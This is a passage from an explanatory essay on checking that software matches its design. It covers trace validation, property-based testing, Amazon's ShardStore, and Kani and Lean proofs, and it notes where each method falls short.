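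This is a metastable failure, in which an event pushes a system into a bad state that it can't leave without intervention, even after the event ends. Brooker and Desai count such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages. The service might never return a wrong value or lose a write, and it might eventually answer every request, so the usual safety and liveness properties can all hold. A two-second deadline would catch the problem. But Newcombe and colleagues thought such deadlines unrealistic for AWS, because its disks, networks and operating systems don't guarantee response times and the services tolerate short delays.

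The October outage also included a failure of this sort. While DynamoDB was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its leases on many of them, and it could not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. Once DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that they timed out before it finished, which added more work to the queue. It recovered only after engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of its machines. AWS engineers increasingly study such behaviour by simulating systems over time, sometimes reusing their TLA+ and P models. A simulation can estimate how long requests will take, which an ordinary TLC run does not do.

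### From the model to the code

When AWS engineers first hear about TLA+, they usually ask how they can know that the code implements the design they checked. "The answer is that we don't," Newcombe and colleagues wrote in 2014, and the published version, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), gives the same answer. They still thought the models worthwhile because coding mistakes are very unlikely to fix a mistake in the design. A model can also help engineers find good invariants to add to the code as checks.

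By 2023, AWS's code contained more than 100 TLA+ models. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche write that an engineer with a hard problem typically writes a model, fixes the design and moves on. They say TLA+ is weak at preventing the code from drifting away from its model. If an agent keeps rewriting the storage service, the model might soon no longer match the code.

Trace validation, which checks that recorded runs of real code are runs the formal model allows, is one way to narrow this gap. The method has four steps:

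1. Engineers choose points where the code completes a step of the model, such as sending a message, and add a log entry at each.
2. They run the code, often under tests that cause failures, and merge the logs from all the machines into one ordered trace.
3. They write a version of the model in which an action can happen only if it matches the next line of the trace, apart from steps that the log leaves out.
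4. TLC searches for a path through this restricted model that accounts for every line.

In the repaired counter design, a worker may write only if the counter still has the value the worker read. Suppose an agent implements this design but forgets the condition. The log records each write and its value, and one run produces "A writes 1, B writes 1". In the model, the second successful write must be a 2, so no path matches the log and the run fails validation. This check doesn't require anyone to work out the right answer for that test or read the code.

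A check can fail because the code is wrong, but also because a log entry is in the wrong place, the mapping between the code's data and the model's variables is mistaken, or the model is too strict. A pass may be weak evidence that the code follows the model, because logs are usually incomplete. If the log for the faulty run recorded only "A writes, B writes", TLC could fill in the values 1 and 2, as if B had read the counter after A's write, and accept the run. Cirstea and colleagues allow such gaps because some values are too large to log or hard to extract from the program, but they recommend logging more where possible to make the search faster and the result more convincing. They found discrepancies between code and model in every program they tried.

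The CCF study describes in detail how trace validation was used on production software. CCF's nodes agree on their log through a protocol that evolved from Raft, a published algorithm in which the nodes elect a leader that copies new entries to the others. The team changed Raft so much that its existing proofs no longer applied. The model had 1,134 lines and described 2,174 lines of C++. It was longer than any of the six AWS models, partly because it had to follow the code closely.

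The engineers spent about a day adding 15 log statements and improving a test program that runs the nodes under one shared clock and can delay or drop their messages. Getting most of the traces to match took about two engineer-months, spread over four months. Writing the restricted model was a minor part of this. Most of the time went into extending TLC, deciding whether the code or the model was wrong in each mismatch, and handling places where the two divided the same work into different steps. For example, the code updated a node's record of the current leadership period and handled a message in one step, but the model used two separate actions, so the team had to let TLC combine them. A second, simpler model, of what CCF's clients can observe, took only about one engineer-week because the team already had the tools and experience.

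The work exposed six serious bugs in the protocol, five in safety and one in liveness, before any of them affected users. TLC found the first without any traces, after 48 hours on a 128-core machine. When operators change the group of nodes, a new leader needs a majority in both the old group and the new one. CCF instead pooled the two groups and required one majority of the total. Suppose operators replace three nodes with five new ones. The pool has eight nodes, so five votes are enough, and the five new nodes can elect a leader alone. Two of the three old nodes, if they haven't received the change, can elect another leader at the same time.

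Trace validation contributed to several of the other discoveries. In one case, traces from the code revealed an error in the model rather than the bug itself. In the model, a leader's record of a follower's progress stayed the same when the follower rejected a message, but the code could reduce it. After the engineers changed one line of the model to match the code, TLC found a 34-state trace in which the leader wrongly treats entries as committed. A test confirmed that the real code could do this.

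Another bug had occurred during existing tests without anyone noticing. A follower could discard log entries that the group needed to preserve committed transactions, but the tests didn't check for that. Trace validation compared the whole run with the model and reported a mismatch. While investigating it, the team found a related bug, in which a follower could report that it held more of the leader's log than it did.

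Engineers found a fourth bug while comparing the code with the model. CCF lacked a check that Raft requires before a leader commits older entries. Their first fix passed every test, so they merged it. Months later, trace validation led them to revise the model, and a random search showed that the fix could violate safety. The team also found the liveness bug after making the model more realistic. A node leaving the group could stop responding too early and permanently prevent the others from making progress.

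MongoDB, a database company, had less success. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes a ten-week attempt in 2020 to validate traces from about 300 handwritten tests and one randomised test. None of the traces matched the model. The engineers spent a month working out how to record a consistent set of values from a multithreaded program. In the model, an old leader also steps down at the instant a new one takes over, but in the code one happens after the other. The engineers had known about this simplification and tried unsuccessfully to correct for it when they processed the logs.

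Howard and colleagues say MongoDB's team had difficulties because it did not use techniques that let TLC infer missing values and combine steps. Davis says the team knew it could log fewer values but worried that the check would then be too permissive to catch every bug. The counter example suggests this worry was justified, though CCF's results show an incomplete log can still expose serious faults. Davis still thinks the method is worthwhile. Davis would now fix every discrepancy as soon as it appears and record easily observed events such as network messages.

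A different team at MongoDB generated tests from a model to check the opposite direction, whether the code can do everything the model allows. The code merged conflicting edits to a list, using 21 rules in about 1,000 lines of C++. An engineer spent two weeks translating the rules into TLA+ and found an infinite loop in the algorithm. With three users each making one edit to a list of three items, the model had 4,913 possible runs, and he turned each into a test. Together the tests exercised every branch of the code, while the handwritten tests covered 21% of branches and millions of randomly generated inputs covered 92%. This worked because the model was small and the tests could control every choice the code made, whereas a multithreaded server makes many choices that a test can't control.

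AWS built PObserve in 2023 to check logs against P specifications. P's documentation explains that service teams valued finding bugs in designs but kept pointing out that they ship the implementation. A team supplies the P specifications it wants to check and a parser that turns its service's logs into timestamped events. PObserve merges the events from all machines into one sequence and passes the relevant events to each specification. Because it uses the service's own logs, it can run in production as well as in tests, whereas CCF's extra log statements are absent from production builds. Production logs cover situations that no tester thought of, but checking them can reveal a lost write only after the service has lost it.

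The company with 40,000 unread lines could use these methods to compare an agent's code with a design that people have examined. Somebody would still have to decide what the code must log and whether those entries are accurate. Like any check on logs, these methods can't refute a liveness property.

The main limitation of trace validation is that it covers only recorded runs. In the faulty counter program, if A finishes before B starts, the log contains "A writes 1, B writes 2" and passes. The gap between reading and writing is so short that nearly every test could run this way. CCF's vote-counting bug stayed hidden in production for a similar reason. Operators added and removed nodes one at a time while the bug was present, so it never caused a safety violation. It might have caused one as soon as they changed several nodes at once.

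## Property-based testing and what a passing run shows

A few handwritten tests may never produce the order of steps that makes the faulty counter program lose an update. Property-based tests try far more situations because a tool generates the inputs, sometimes millions of them. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced such a tool for Haskell, and most major programming languages now have one.

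### From a property to a short counterexample

In QuickCheck, a property is an ordinary function that returns true or false. *Property Testing using QuickCheck* (Vasconcelos, 2021) uses the example that reversing a list twice returns the original list. QuickCheck tries this on 100 random lists and reports that all 100 passed. If the programmer claims that reversing a list once leaves it unchanged, QuickCheck prints a list for which this is false. The correct property is only a partial specification, because a "reverse" function that returns its input unchanged would also satisfy it.

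For the storage service, the property could be that every reply matches the reply of the thirty-line dictionary. The programmer also needs a generator to produce the random inputs, which here are sequences of store, request, delete and clean-up commands. Cleaning up frees the space that deleted values occupied. It should never change a reply, so the dictionary ignores it. Each run starts with an empty service and an empty dictionary.

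Suppose the service keeps a list of the keys it has deleted, and cleaning up removes everything stored under those keys. The agent that wrote the code forgot to take a key off the list when a client stores it again. After a random sequence of 40 commands, the service replies "not found" and the dictionary replies 8,213. Most of those commands have nothing to do with the fault, so the tool shrinks the sequence. It removes a command or lowers a number, runs the test again, and keeps the change if the test still fails. When no further change keeps the failure, it prints what remains:

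1. Store 0 under "a".
2. Delete "a".
3. Store 0 under "a".
4. Clean up.
5. Request "a".

Removing any one of these commands would make the test pass. Shrinking doesn't always find the shortest failing sequence, and it works poorly if the same commands can pass on one run and fail on the next. Engineers therefore try to remove or control every source of nondeterminism in the program they test.

### Why properties are hard to find

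*Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports on 30 interviews with developers at Jane Street, a trading firm that uses the method heavily. In 16 of them, developers said writing specifications slowed them down. One described a server whose behaviour was too nuanced to capture in logical properties. Another could tell at a glance whether an output was acceptable but found it hard to turn that judgement into a rule. Hidden state and interactions with outside systems made specifications even harder to write.

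Most of these developers avoided the difficulty by choosing code for which a property was easy to find. The table lists the kinds of property they used most, with examples for the storage service.

| Kind of property | Example | Interviews | A faulty service that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a simpler model or another version | Every reply matches the dictionary's | 17 | One with the same mistake as the dictionary |
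| Round trip | Encrypting and then decrypting a record returns the original | 11 | One that does neither |
| Invariant or mathematical law | The index is in order after every command | 11 | One that drops entries from the index |
| No crash | No sequence of commands crashes the service | 7 | One that returns wrong values |

Agreement with a model is by far the strongest of these, because the model specifies the correct reply to every sequence of commands it accepts. But someone has to write the model, and this is easier when the system does something simple in a complicated way. A storage service is a good example, since most of its 40,000 lines of code exist to make a dictionary fast and durable, whereas a program that drafts legal letters has no such model.

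In ten of the interviews, developers said property-based tests had found bugs that their other methods missed. Nearly all the interviewees were experienced with the method and liked it, and the interviewers research it, so the study probably understates how hard beginners find property-based testing. AI agents can now write the properties themselves, as Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Spec-Driven PBT*.

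### Generating rare situations

Even a good property won't expose a bug if the generator never produces an input that triggers it. Goldstein and colleagues illustrate this with a function that inserts a number into a binary search tree. In such a tree, everything to the left of a number is smaller and everything to its right is larger. The property is that inserting a number into a valid tree gives another valid tree, so the test needs valid trees to start from.

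The easiest generator makes random trees and discards the invalid ones. But if a tree of a given shape holds seven different numbers, only one of their 5,040 possible arrangements is valid. With ten numbers, only one in 3.6 million is. Nearly all the trees that remain are therefore tiny, and the test might pass without including a large one. A programmer can write a generator that builds only valid trees, but several of the developers at Jane Street called this work tedious.

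A command generator also can't control how threads interleave or when messages arrive. To control these, engineers at AWS use deterministic simulation, running a whole distributed system in a single thread on a simulator that controls which task runs next, how much time passes and the order in which messages arrive. Brooker and Desai explain that developers can specify orders that have caused problems before, test random orders, or explore every possible order. Because the simulator controls all of these factors, it can also replay a failing run exactly.

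The counter program shows how much this can help. Its two workers may almost never overlap on a real machine, but suppose a simulator tosses a coin before each step to choose which worker goes next. After one worker reads, half the time the other reads before the first has written, and an update is lost. The fault therefore appears in half of all runs, and the chance of missing it in ten runs is one in 1,024.

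In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause failures such as a disk error, a lost message or a crashed machine. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues in which 92% of the catastrophic failures examined began when a distributed system mishandled a non-fatal error. Ordinary use rarely runs the code that handles such errors, so mistakes in it can go unnoticed for years. Amazon's retail business ran 733 fault-injection experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. Fault injection catches more bugs when engineers compare the results with a formal specification than when they only look for errors in metrics and logs.

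### ShardStore

ShardStore is the program that keeps customers' data on the disks of S3's storage machines. It is the best-documented case of a company using these methods together on a large program, and it is about as long as the agent's storage service. It had 44,048 lines of Rust and already held hundreds of petabytes when Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) described its testing in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3*. Its engineers changed it frequently, and they judged a full proof impractical. An earlier verified key-value store had needed seven lines of proof for each line of code, and at that rate ShardStore would have needed more than 300,000 lines of proof.

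The team wrote a reference model for each main component. The component that records where each piece of data is stored on disk uses a complex tree, but its model is a simple hash table. The models totalled 450 lines. The formal methods experts first wrote them in specialised modelling languages, then switched to Rust so that ShardStore's engineers could maintain them. Those engineers also used the models in place of real components in unit tests, which gave them another reason to keep the models up to date.

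The basic requirement was that ShardStore and its model hold the same keys and values after every operation. But a crash may legitimately lose a write that has not yet reached the disk, and some overlapping operations are still unfinished when the two are compared. The team therefore checked three kinds of run separately.

| Kind of run | Method | Lines of checks | Issues found |
|---|---|---|---|
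| One operation at a time, no crashes | Property-based tests | 4,860 | 5 |
| One operation at a time, with crashes | Property-based tests | 2,661 | 5 |
| Overlapping operations, no crashes | Exploring the orders in which threads can run | 901 | 6 |

**Runs without crashes.** The generator mixed requests with background work, such as reclaiming disk space, and with clean restarts. The tests used the real code for everything above the disk and simulated the disk in memory. They could also make a disk operation fail. After such a failure, the tests allowed ShardStore to return no data, but never the wrong data. Because this relaxed rule might hide unrelated bugs, the team ran the tests both with and without disk failures.

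Purely random requests would have tested very little. The test of the index used 32-bit keys, and there are about 4.3 billion of these. If 50 of them are in use, a random request finds one about once in 86 million attempts. Almost every request would return "not found" from both ShardStore and the model, and the test would pass without reading stored data. The team therefore biased the generator toward keys it had already stored and toward sizes close to that of a disk page, where bugs are common. Imitating real customers' request patterns made no difference. In general, the team preferred plain randomness unless it had figures showing that a bias helped, because a bias can build the engineers' assumptions into the tests.

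ShardStore can report whether a particular write has safely reached the disk. The tests require that if it reports a write as safe and then crashes, the data must still be readable afterwards, unless a later write has replaced it. A version that never reported any write as safe would pass this test, so the team also required ShardStore to report every write as safe after a clean shutdown.

One bug that these tests found shows what kind of coincidence they can reach. ShardStore writes data in chunks. Each chunk begins with two fixed marker bytes and a random identifier, and ends with a second copy of the identifier. When ShardStore reclaims space, it scans a region of the disk and accepts a chunk as intact if the two copies match. The bug could lose data as follows:

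1. ShardStore writes chunk A, which is slightly too long for its page. The last two bytes of its closing identifier fall on the next page.
2. The machine crashes after the first page has reached the disk but before the second has. Chunk A is now incomplete, but ShardStore had not reported it as safe, so this is allowed.
3. After restarting, ShardStore writes chunk B at the start of the second page and reports it as safe.
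4. ShardStore scans the region to reclaim space. Chunk B's two marker bytes are where the end of A's identifier should be. If the identifier happened to end in those same two bytes, A appears to be intact.
5. ShardStore continues from the apparent end of A, which is already inside B, and so misses B. When it resets the region, B is lost.

The bug appears only when a random identifier ends in two particular bytes, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance, and when a chunk is the right size and a crash happens at the right moment. It came from a planned change to the code that reclaims space. The developer found it by running the tests on their own machine before sending the change for review.

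To check overlapping operations, the team ran the real code under many different thread orders. The results had to be the same as if the operations had happened one at a time in some order. For small, critical pieces, a tool called Loom tried every thread order. Larger tests involved tens of thousands of steps, and some over a million, so the team built a second tool, Shuttle, which tries orders at random.

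Loom found a bug similar to the lost update. One thread had written part of the index to disk but had not yet recorded where. A second thread, which was reclaiming space, found no reference to the new data and discarded it. The first thread then recorded a location that no longer held anything.

The checks stopped 16 issues before they reached production. At least two were errors in the reference models, not in ShardStore. For one of these two errors, shrinking reduced the failing sequence from 61 operations, including nine crashes and 226 KiB of writes, to six operations, including one crash and two bytes of writes. Not every issue would have caused a customer to lose data, since S3 keeps copies on several machines. But if a storage machine had lost its data in a crash, the repair would have been large and resource-intensive.

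The models and checks came to 8,872 lines, or 20% of the size of the implementation. AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* gives 13% instead, but that seems to be roughly their share of the entire codebase, including ordinary tests. Two formal methods experts worked on the project for nine months and a third for three, a total of 1.75 person-years. seL4's correctness proof took 20.5 person-years, for a kernel less than a fifth as long as ShardStore's implementation. ShardStore's engineers, none of whom had a background in formal methods, later took over most of the work. When Bornholt and colleagues counted, those engineers had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the test code.

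The savings came partly from leaving things out:

- **Crashes during overlapping operations.** The team had no effective automatic way to check these. The DynamoDB bug with the 35-step trace needed failures to overlap with other work, so this is a serious gap.
- **Running out of disk space.** A test that keeps writing must eventually fill the disk. To tell a bug from an expected failure, the test would need to know how much space ShardStore's own records should take up, and the models didn't include this.
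- **Speed and availability.** S3 relied on load tests and gradual deployment for these.
- **Other parts of the code.** The team was still working on checks for message parsing, request routing and business logic. It also lacked complete models for some control-plane operations, which S3 uses to manage its storage machines.

### What ten million passing runs show

The team routinely ran tens of millions of random sequences before each deployment. If each run independently fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* runs pass is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. This chance falls below 5% once *pN* is more than about 3, so if all *N* runs pass, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*.

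After QuickCheck's 100 passing lists, the bound is 3%. After ten million passing runs, it is three in ten million. A service that performs a million similar operations per second could have a failure rate just under this bound and still fail every three or four seconds. With 300 million passing runs, the time between failures would be about 100 seconds. Lowering the bound to one failure per year would take about 95 trillion passing runs. The actual failure rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero, but the passing runs alone can't show that it is.

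The calculation also assumes that every run tests the same version of the program. If an agent changes the storage service after nine million runs, those runs don't count towards the bound for the new version unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect their results. Rerunning the same inputs on the same code adds no evidence.

Most importantly, *p* is the failure rate for the generator's inputs, which may differ greatly from those of real users. Suppose a fault affects only values of exactly 4,096 bytes, and the generator picks sizes evenly between one byte and a million. A thousand runs with one value each would miss the fault 99.9% of the time. If the generator instead picks half its sizes from the 21 nearest to 4,096, it tests the faulty size about once in 42 runs, and a thousand runs are almost certain to find the fault.

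This kind of bias otherwise has little downside. If the other half of the runs still follow the pattern of real use, the failure rate in real use can be at most twice the rate in the tests, so the bound rises only from 3/*N* to 6/*N*. The tests give no bound on the failure rate for inputs that the generator never produces.

ShardStore's tests once missed a bug for much the same reason. An engineer had added a cache, which keeps recently used data in memory so that the program doesn't have to fetch it again. Every test used a cache so large that it nearly always held the data, so the tests rarely ran the code that handles data missing from the cache. A later change introduced a bug into that code. The tests passed, and a person found the bug while reviewing the change. Once the team made the cache smaller, the same tests found the bug. Another ten million runs with the large cache would have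 lowered the bound but probably still missed the bug.

AWS is too generous when it says that the team's approach offers "nearly all of the benefits of traditional formal proofs". A proof covers inputs that nobody thought to generate, and Bornholt and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can miss bugs that a verified storage system would have excluded. They knew of no such bug that had reached production, but ShardStore was still being rolled out at the time.

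### Planting faults to test the tests

A passing run can mean that the program is correct or that the tests are weak. To help tell which, developers can measure code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests execute. ShardStore's team began tracking it partly because of the cache bug. Coverage reveals code that the tests never reach, but it doesn't show whether the tests would detect bugs in the code they do execute. *Etna* (2026), which presents a platform for comparing generators, rejects coverage as a measure because higher coverage doesn't always lead to finding more bugs.

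*Etna* instead uses mutation testing, the method Zhang and Zhai applied to postconditions. Each mutant is a copy of the program with a planted fault, such as "less than or equal to" in place of "less than". Some changes don't affect whether the property holds, so no test of that property could detect them. *Etna*'s developers avoid this problem by choosing the faults by hand and ensuring that each one violates the property.

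*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) used mutation testing on 40 Python projects. On average, each property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. Shukla and colleagues note that the advantage remained after controlling for coverage. This is strong evidence that one property-based test is more effective than one unit test. But a property-based test tries many inputs and can take much longer to write, so the result doesn't show which kind finds more faults per hour of work.

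Ravi and Coblenz also found that tests that check for exceptions, check types or check that a collection contains an item were over 19 times as effective at finding mutants as tests of other kinds of property. This is surprising, because a test that only checks for exceptions passes on any wrong answer that doesn't raise one. Perhaps many of the planted faults make the program crash. If so, the result reflects the choice of mutants more than how well each kind of property would catch a subtle mistake.

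A similar caution applies to their finding that, of the mutants the tests found, 76% were found within the first 20 inputs. For faults like these, a few dozen inputs provide most of the benefit. That suits the developers at Jane Street, who allowed their tests between 50 milliseconds and 30 seconds to avoid slowing down their work. But 20 inputs would almost never reveal ShardStore's identifier bug. Even if every input had the right chunk size and the right crash, only about one in 3,300 sets of 20 inputs would include a matching identifier.

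Few developers check their tests this carefully. In 11 of the Jane Street interviews, developers admitted they didn't think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective. Some had stopped improving a test after it caught a couple of bugs. In seven interviews, developers said they had planted bugs to see whether their tests would find them, and in eight they had looked through examples their generators produced. QuickCheck's tools for observing the distribution of its test data can reveal that nearly every tree is tiny or that nearly every request returns "not found".

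The company could do the same with the agent's storage service before relying on ten million passing runs. It could remove the line that saves a confirmed write to disk, or make the service return the previous value of a key, and see whether the tests fail. If ShardStore's team had planted a fault in the code that runs when data is missing from the cache, the tests would probably still have passed, and the team would have learned about the gap before a real bug appeared there.

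## Proving selected properties of running code

A test with a badly chosen input generator can miss a fault even after ten million runs. A proof doesn't need a generator, because it treats the input as an unknown and shows that the property holds for every possible value.

Engineers at AWS compared the two methods on s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a network protocol. One of its functions calculates how much data fits in the space left in a packet. The packet must also record the data's length, and this record needs more bytes once the length passes certain values. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) report that random testing ran this function more than 16 million times without finding a fault. Kani, their tool for checking Rust programs, found one in 20 seconds, near the point where the record grows from one byte to two.

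Kani translates the code and the property into a logical formula that has a solution only if some input breaks the property. A solver then either finds such an input or shows that there is none. TLC's search is also exhaustive, but it checks a model of the design, while Kani checks the code itself. Kani covers less at a time, though, usually one function and whatever it calls, running in a single thread. It couldn't find the lost update in the counter program, which occurs only with two workers.

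### What a prover must establish

Firecracker, the program that runs virtual machines for some of AWS's services, includes a short function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

```
gcd(x, y):
    a = x
    b = y
    while b is not 0:
        (a, b) = (b, remainder of a divided by b)
    return a
```

For 48 and 18, the pair (a, b) goes from (48, 18) to (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and the function returns 6.

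A precondition is what the caller must guarantee, here that *x* and *y* are positive. A suitable postcondition might be that the result divides both *x* and *y*. Since nobody can try every pair of 64-bit numbers, the proof uses an invariant for the loop: *a* is positive, and the common divisors of *a* and *b* are exactly those of *x* and *y*. The prover must establish five things:

1. The invariant holds before the loop starts, when *a* is *x* and *b* is *y*.
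2. Each pass keeps it true. *a* is a multiple of *b* plus the remainder, so any number that divides *b* and the remainder also divides *a*, and any number that divides *a* and *b* also divides the remainder.
3. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition. At that point *b* is 0, which every positive number divides, so the common divisors of *x* and *y* are exactly the divisors of *a*, including *a* itself.
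4. The loop does end. The remainder is always smaller than *b*, so *b* keeps falling and can't go below 0.
5. No step crashes. Dividing by *b* would crash if *b* were 0, but the loop stops first.

Delmas and colleagues first tried to check the function without an invariant. Kani had to follow the loop through as many as 93 passes and hadn't finished after an hour. With the invariant, it completed all its checks in about half a second. But the solver couldn't complete the third step for the divisibility postcondition, so they proved only that the result is positive. A function that always returned 1 would also satisfy this contract, and even the divisibility postcondition, which doesn't require the *greatest* common divisor.

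A weak postcondition may still be enough for the caller. Firecracker divides by the result to simplify a ratio, and dividing by a positive number can't crash. When Kani checks the calling code, it can use the contract in place of the function, which cuts the time from hours to seconds. But Kani then can't prove anything about the caller that depends on the result being a divisor.

### Memory errors and crashes

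The easiest properties to prove need no specification from the programmer. Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, except in blocks marked "unsafe". Kani checks operations in those blocks for several kinds of memory error. It also looks for common causes of crashes, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Kani only needs a harness, a short function that calls the code with arbitrary inputs, and a tool can often write it. For Rust's standard library, one tool generated 16,748 harnesses, of which Kani verified 11,970, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. In August 2026, the company Runtime Verification announced a proof that one component of Android never crashes while decoding messages from other programs, whatever bytes they contain.

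Even checking only for crashes can expose many bugs. The developer of Hifitime, a time library used in aerospace, had little experience with formal verification, but the 11 harnesses he wrote to check for crashes revealed eight kinds of bug that 78 tests had missed.

But code that never crashes can still return wrong answers. When Hifitime converted certain negative durations into nanoseconds, it subtracted where it should have added. Delmas and colleagues found this error only when they checked whether converting a duration to nanoseconds and back gave the original duration. One of the library's own tests had the wrong answer as its expected result. They wrote 1,674 lines of harnesses for about 9,500 lines of code. Projects using Verus, a tool that can prove more complex properties of Rust code, have needed about five lines of proof for each line of code.

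### Firecracker's device boundary

To prove that a security boundary holds, engineers must also describe what an attacker can do. Firecracker lets customers who don't trust each other share a physical machine, each in a separate virtual machine called a guest. A guest uses the disk or network by putting requests in a queue in memory it shares with Firecracker, and a malicious guest can write anything to that memory.

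The Kani Rust Verifier Blog's *Using Kani to Validate Security Boundaries in AWS Firecracker* (2023) describes a proof about this queue. To avoid constant interruptions, a guest can ask Firecracker to notify it only after answering a particular request. Firecracker must then send that notification. Kani proved that it does so for any contents of the shared memory, but under these assumptions:

- The queue has exactly 256 entries, the most that Firecracker allows.
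- The parts of the queue are at fixed addresses. Allowing arbitrary ones would have made the formula too large.
- The guest's memory is a single region, which is true only of guests with less than 2 GB.
- Every address is correctly aligned, because the engineers replaced the system call behind that check with a stub, a simple stand-in.

Kani also followed each loop for a limited number of passes, but this is a smaller concern because Kani reports an error if the limit is too low. It gives no such warning about the other assumptions.

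Brooker and Desai write that the critical properties of this boundary hold "no matter what the guest attempts to do". That claim is too strong for the notification proof, which covers any contents of the queue but only one location for it. Kani checks one thread at a time, so it also doesn't cover what happens if the guest changes the memory while Firecracker is reading it. Other harnesses varied the queue's location, and one revealed that a guest could crash Firecracker by placing part of the queue in a reserved range of addresses.

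Another proof concerned the limit on how much data each guest can transfer. A guest receives tokens as time passes and uses them to transfer data. Suppose it receives two tokens every three nanoseconds, and 11 nanoseconds have passed. Firecracker granted seven tokens, which correspond to 10.5 nanoseconds, but rounded that time down and counted only ten nanoseconds as used. The other half nanosecond could then count again toward later tokens. In some cases, this let guests exceed their limit by up to 0.01%.

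The engineers had already written a proof by hand that such errors stayed within a safe bound. It contained a mistake about rounding negative numbers, which they discovered only when Kani rejected code they expected to pass. By 2023 they were running 27 harnesses on every code change, in about 15 minutes, so nobody had to redo these proofs by hand.

### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

The next step up is to show that a program always agrees with a reference. AWS partly took this approach with Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. One rule might permit users to edit lists they own, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies to it and no "forbid" rule does.

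The team wrote Cedar twice, once as a simple model for proofs and once in Rust for production. Brooker and Desai describe a version with the model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that leaves much of the proof work to an automatic solver. By 2024 the team was using Lean, in which people or programs write out more of the proof and a small program called the kernel checks it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,673 lines for the model, 5,714 for the proofs and 15,693 for the production code.

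The team proved seven properties of the model:

- If any "forbid" rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If no "permit" rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If Cedar allows a request, some "permit" rule applied.
- The order of the rules, and any duplicates, make no difference.
- Cedar can skip rules that its selection procedure considers irrelevant without changing the decision.
- If Cedar's validator accepts a rule, evaluating that rule never causes a type error, such as comparing two users with "less than".
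- Every function finishes.

A version of Cedar that denied every request and rejected every rule would have all seven of these properties. The model rules out such a version because it defines, in a few readable lines, when Cedar must allow a request. The production code therefore needs to agree with the model, not just have these properties.

The team tests this agreement but hasn't proved it. Every day, a tool generates millions of rules and requests and compares the two versions' answers. These comparisons found 10 bugs, and other property-based tests found 11. The team found four more while working on the proofs, including one that could make the validator run forever. The random tests had missed that bug because they were extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered it.

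The tests also missed a bug in the Rust code for the "in" operator, which decides whether a user belongs to a group. Many access rules depend on this operator. No proof about the model could have revealed the bug, because it was in the Rust code. Kani later found another bug that the comparisons had missed, a crash when Cedar searched a string for certain characters.

The team considered two ways to close this gap. It could have run the Lean version in production, but few programmers know Lean, and debugging the C code that Lean generates would have been difficult. It could also have proved the Rust code correct directly, but in 2024 the available tools didn't support enough of the language. Disselkoen and colleagues expected these trade-offs to change as the tools improved.

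### Bugs in verified systems

A proof covers every input only if its assumptions are true. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested such assumptions in three research systems that keep data on several machines. Each system had a machine-checked proof, but the study found 16 bugs across the three.

| Location | Bugs | Example | What the proof assumed |
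|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash could lose data | A crash can't interrupt a set of disk operations |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification let one request take effect twice | The specification includes everything that users need |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make IronFleet's tool accept incorrect programs | The tool's result is correct |

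The Verdi bug could lose confirmed writes, which is the failure that the company with the storage service wants to rule out. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could crash or hang a server. In one case, code that came directly from verified code overflowed its memory, because the proof didn't cover how much memory the program would use.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated IronFleet's gap by changing seven lines of code so that the system no longer recognised repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. If a client sent a request to add one to a counter and the network delivered it twice, the counter could go up by two.

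Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in how the systems implemented their protocols, though mature unverified systems often have them. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the search could have missed some bugs. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, so a team with limited time for testing should spend much of it on the code around the verified part. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for this code, the specifications and the tools, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

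A 2026 case follows the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes random tests of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the application's own code. They did find a way to make the program unavailable, which the specification hadn't ruled out, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

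The proof checker can also be wrong. Openwall (2026) reports that a bug in Lean's kernel let somebody publish a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and that an independent checker also accepted the disproof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that made a short, bogus proof look valid. Few people would write such proofs by accident, so these bugs matter most when the author is trying to get a false proof accepted.

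### If AI makes full proof cheap

Most of these projects proved only a few properties because proofs took so much work, which is the obstacle Kleppmann emphasises. If AI can do that work, a company might as well ask for a full proof.

AI models were already fairly good at writing programs and proving them correct in 2025. Bursuc and colleagues gave them formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it met the specification. The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the tasks weren't the same in all three languages.

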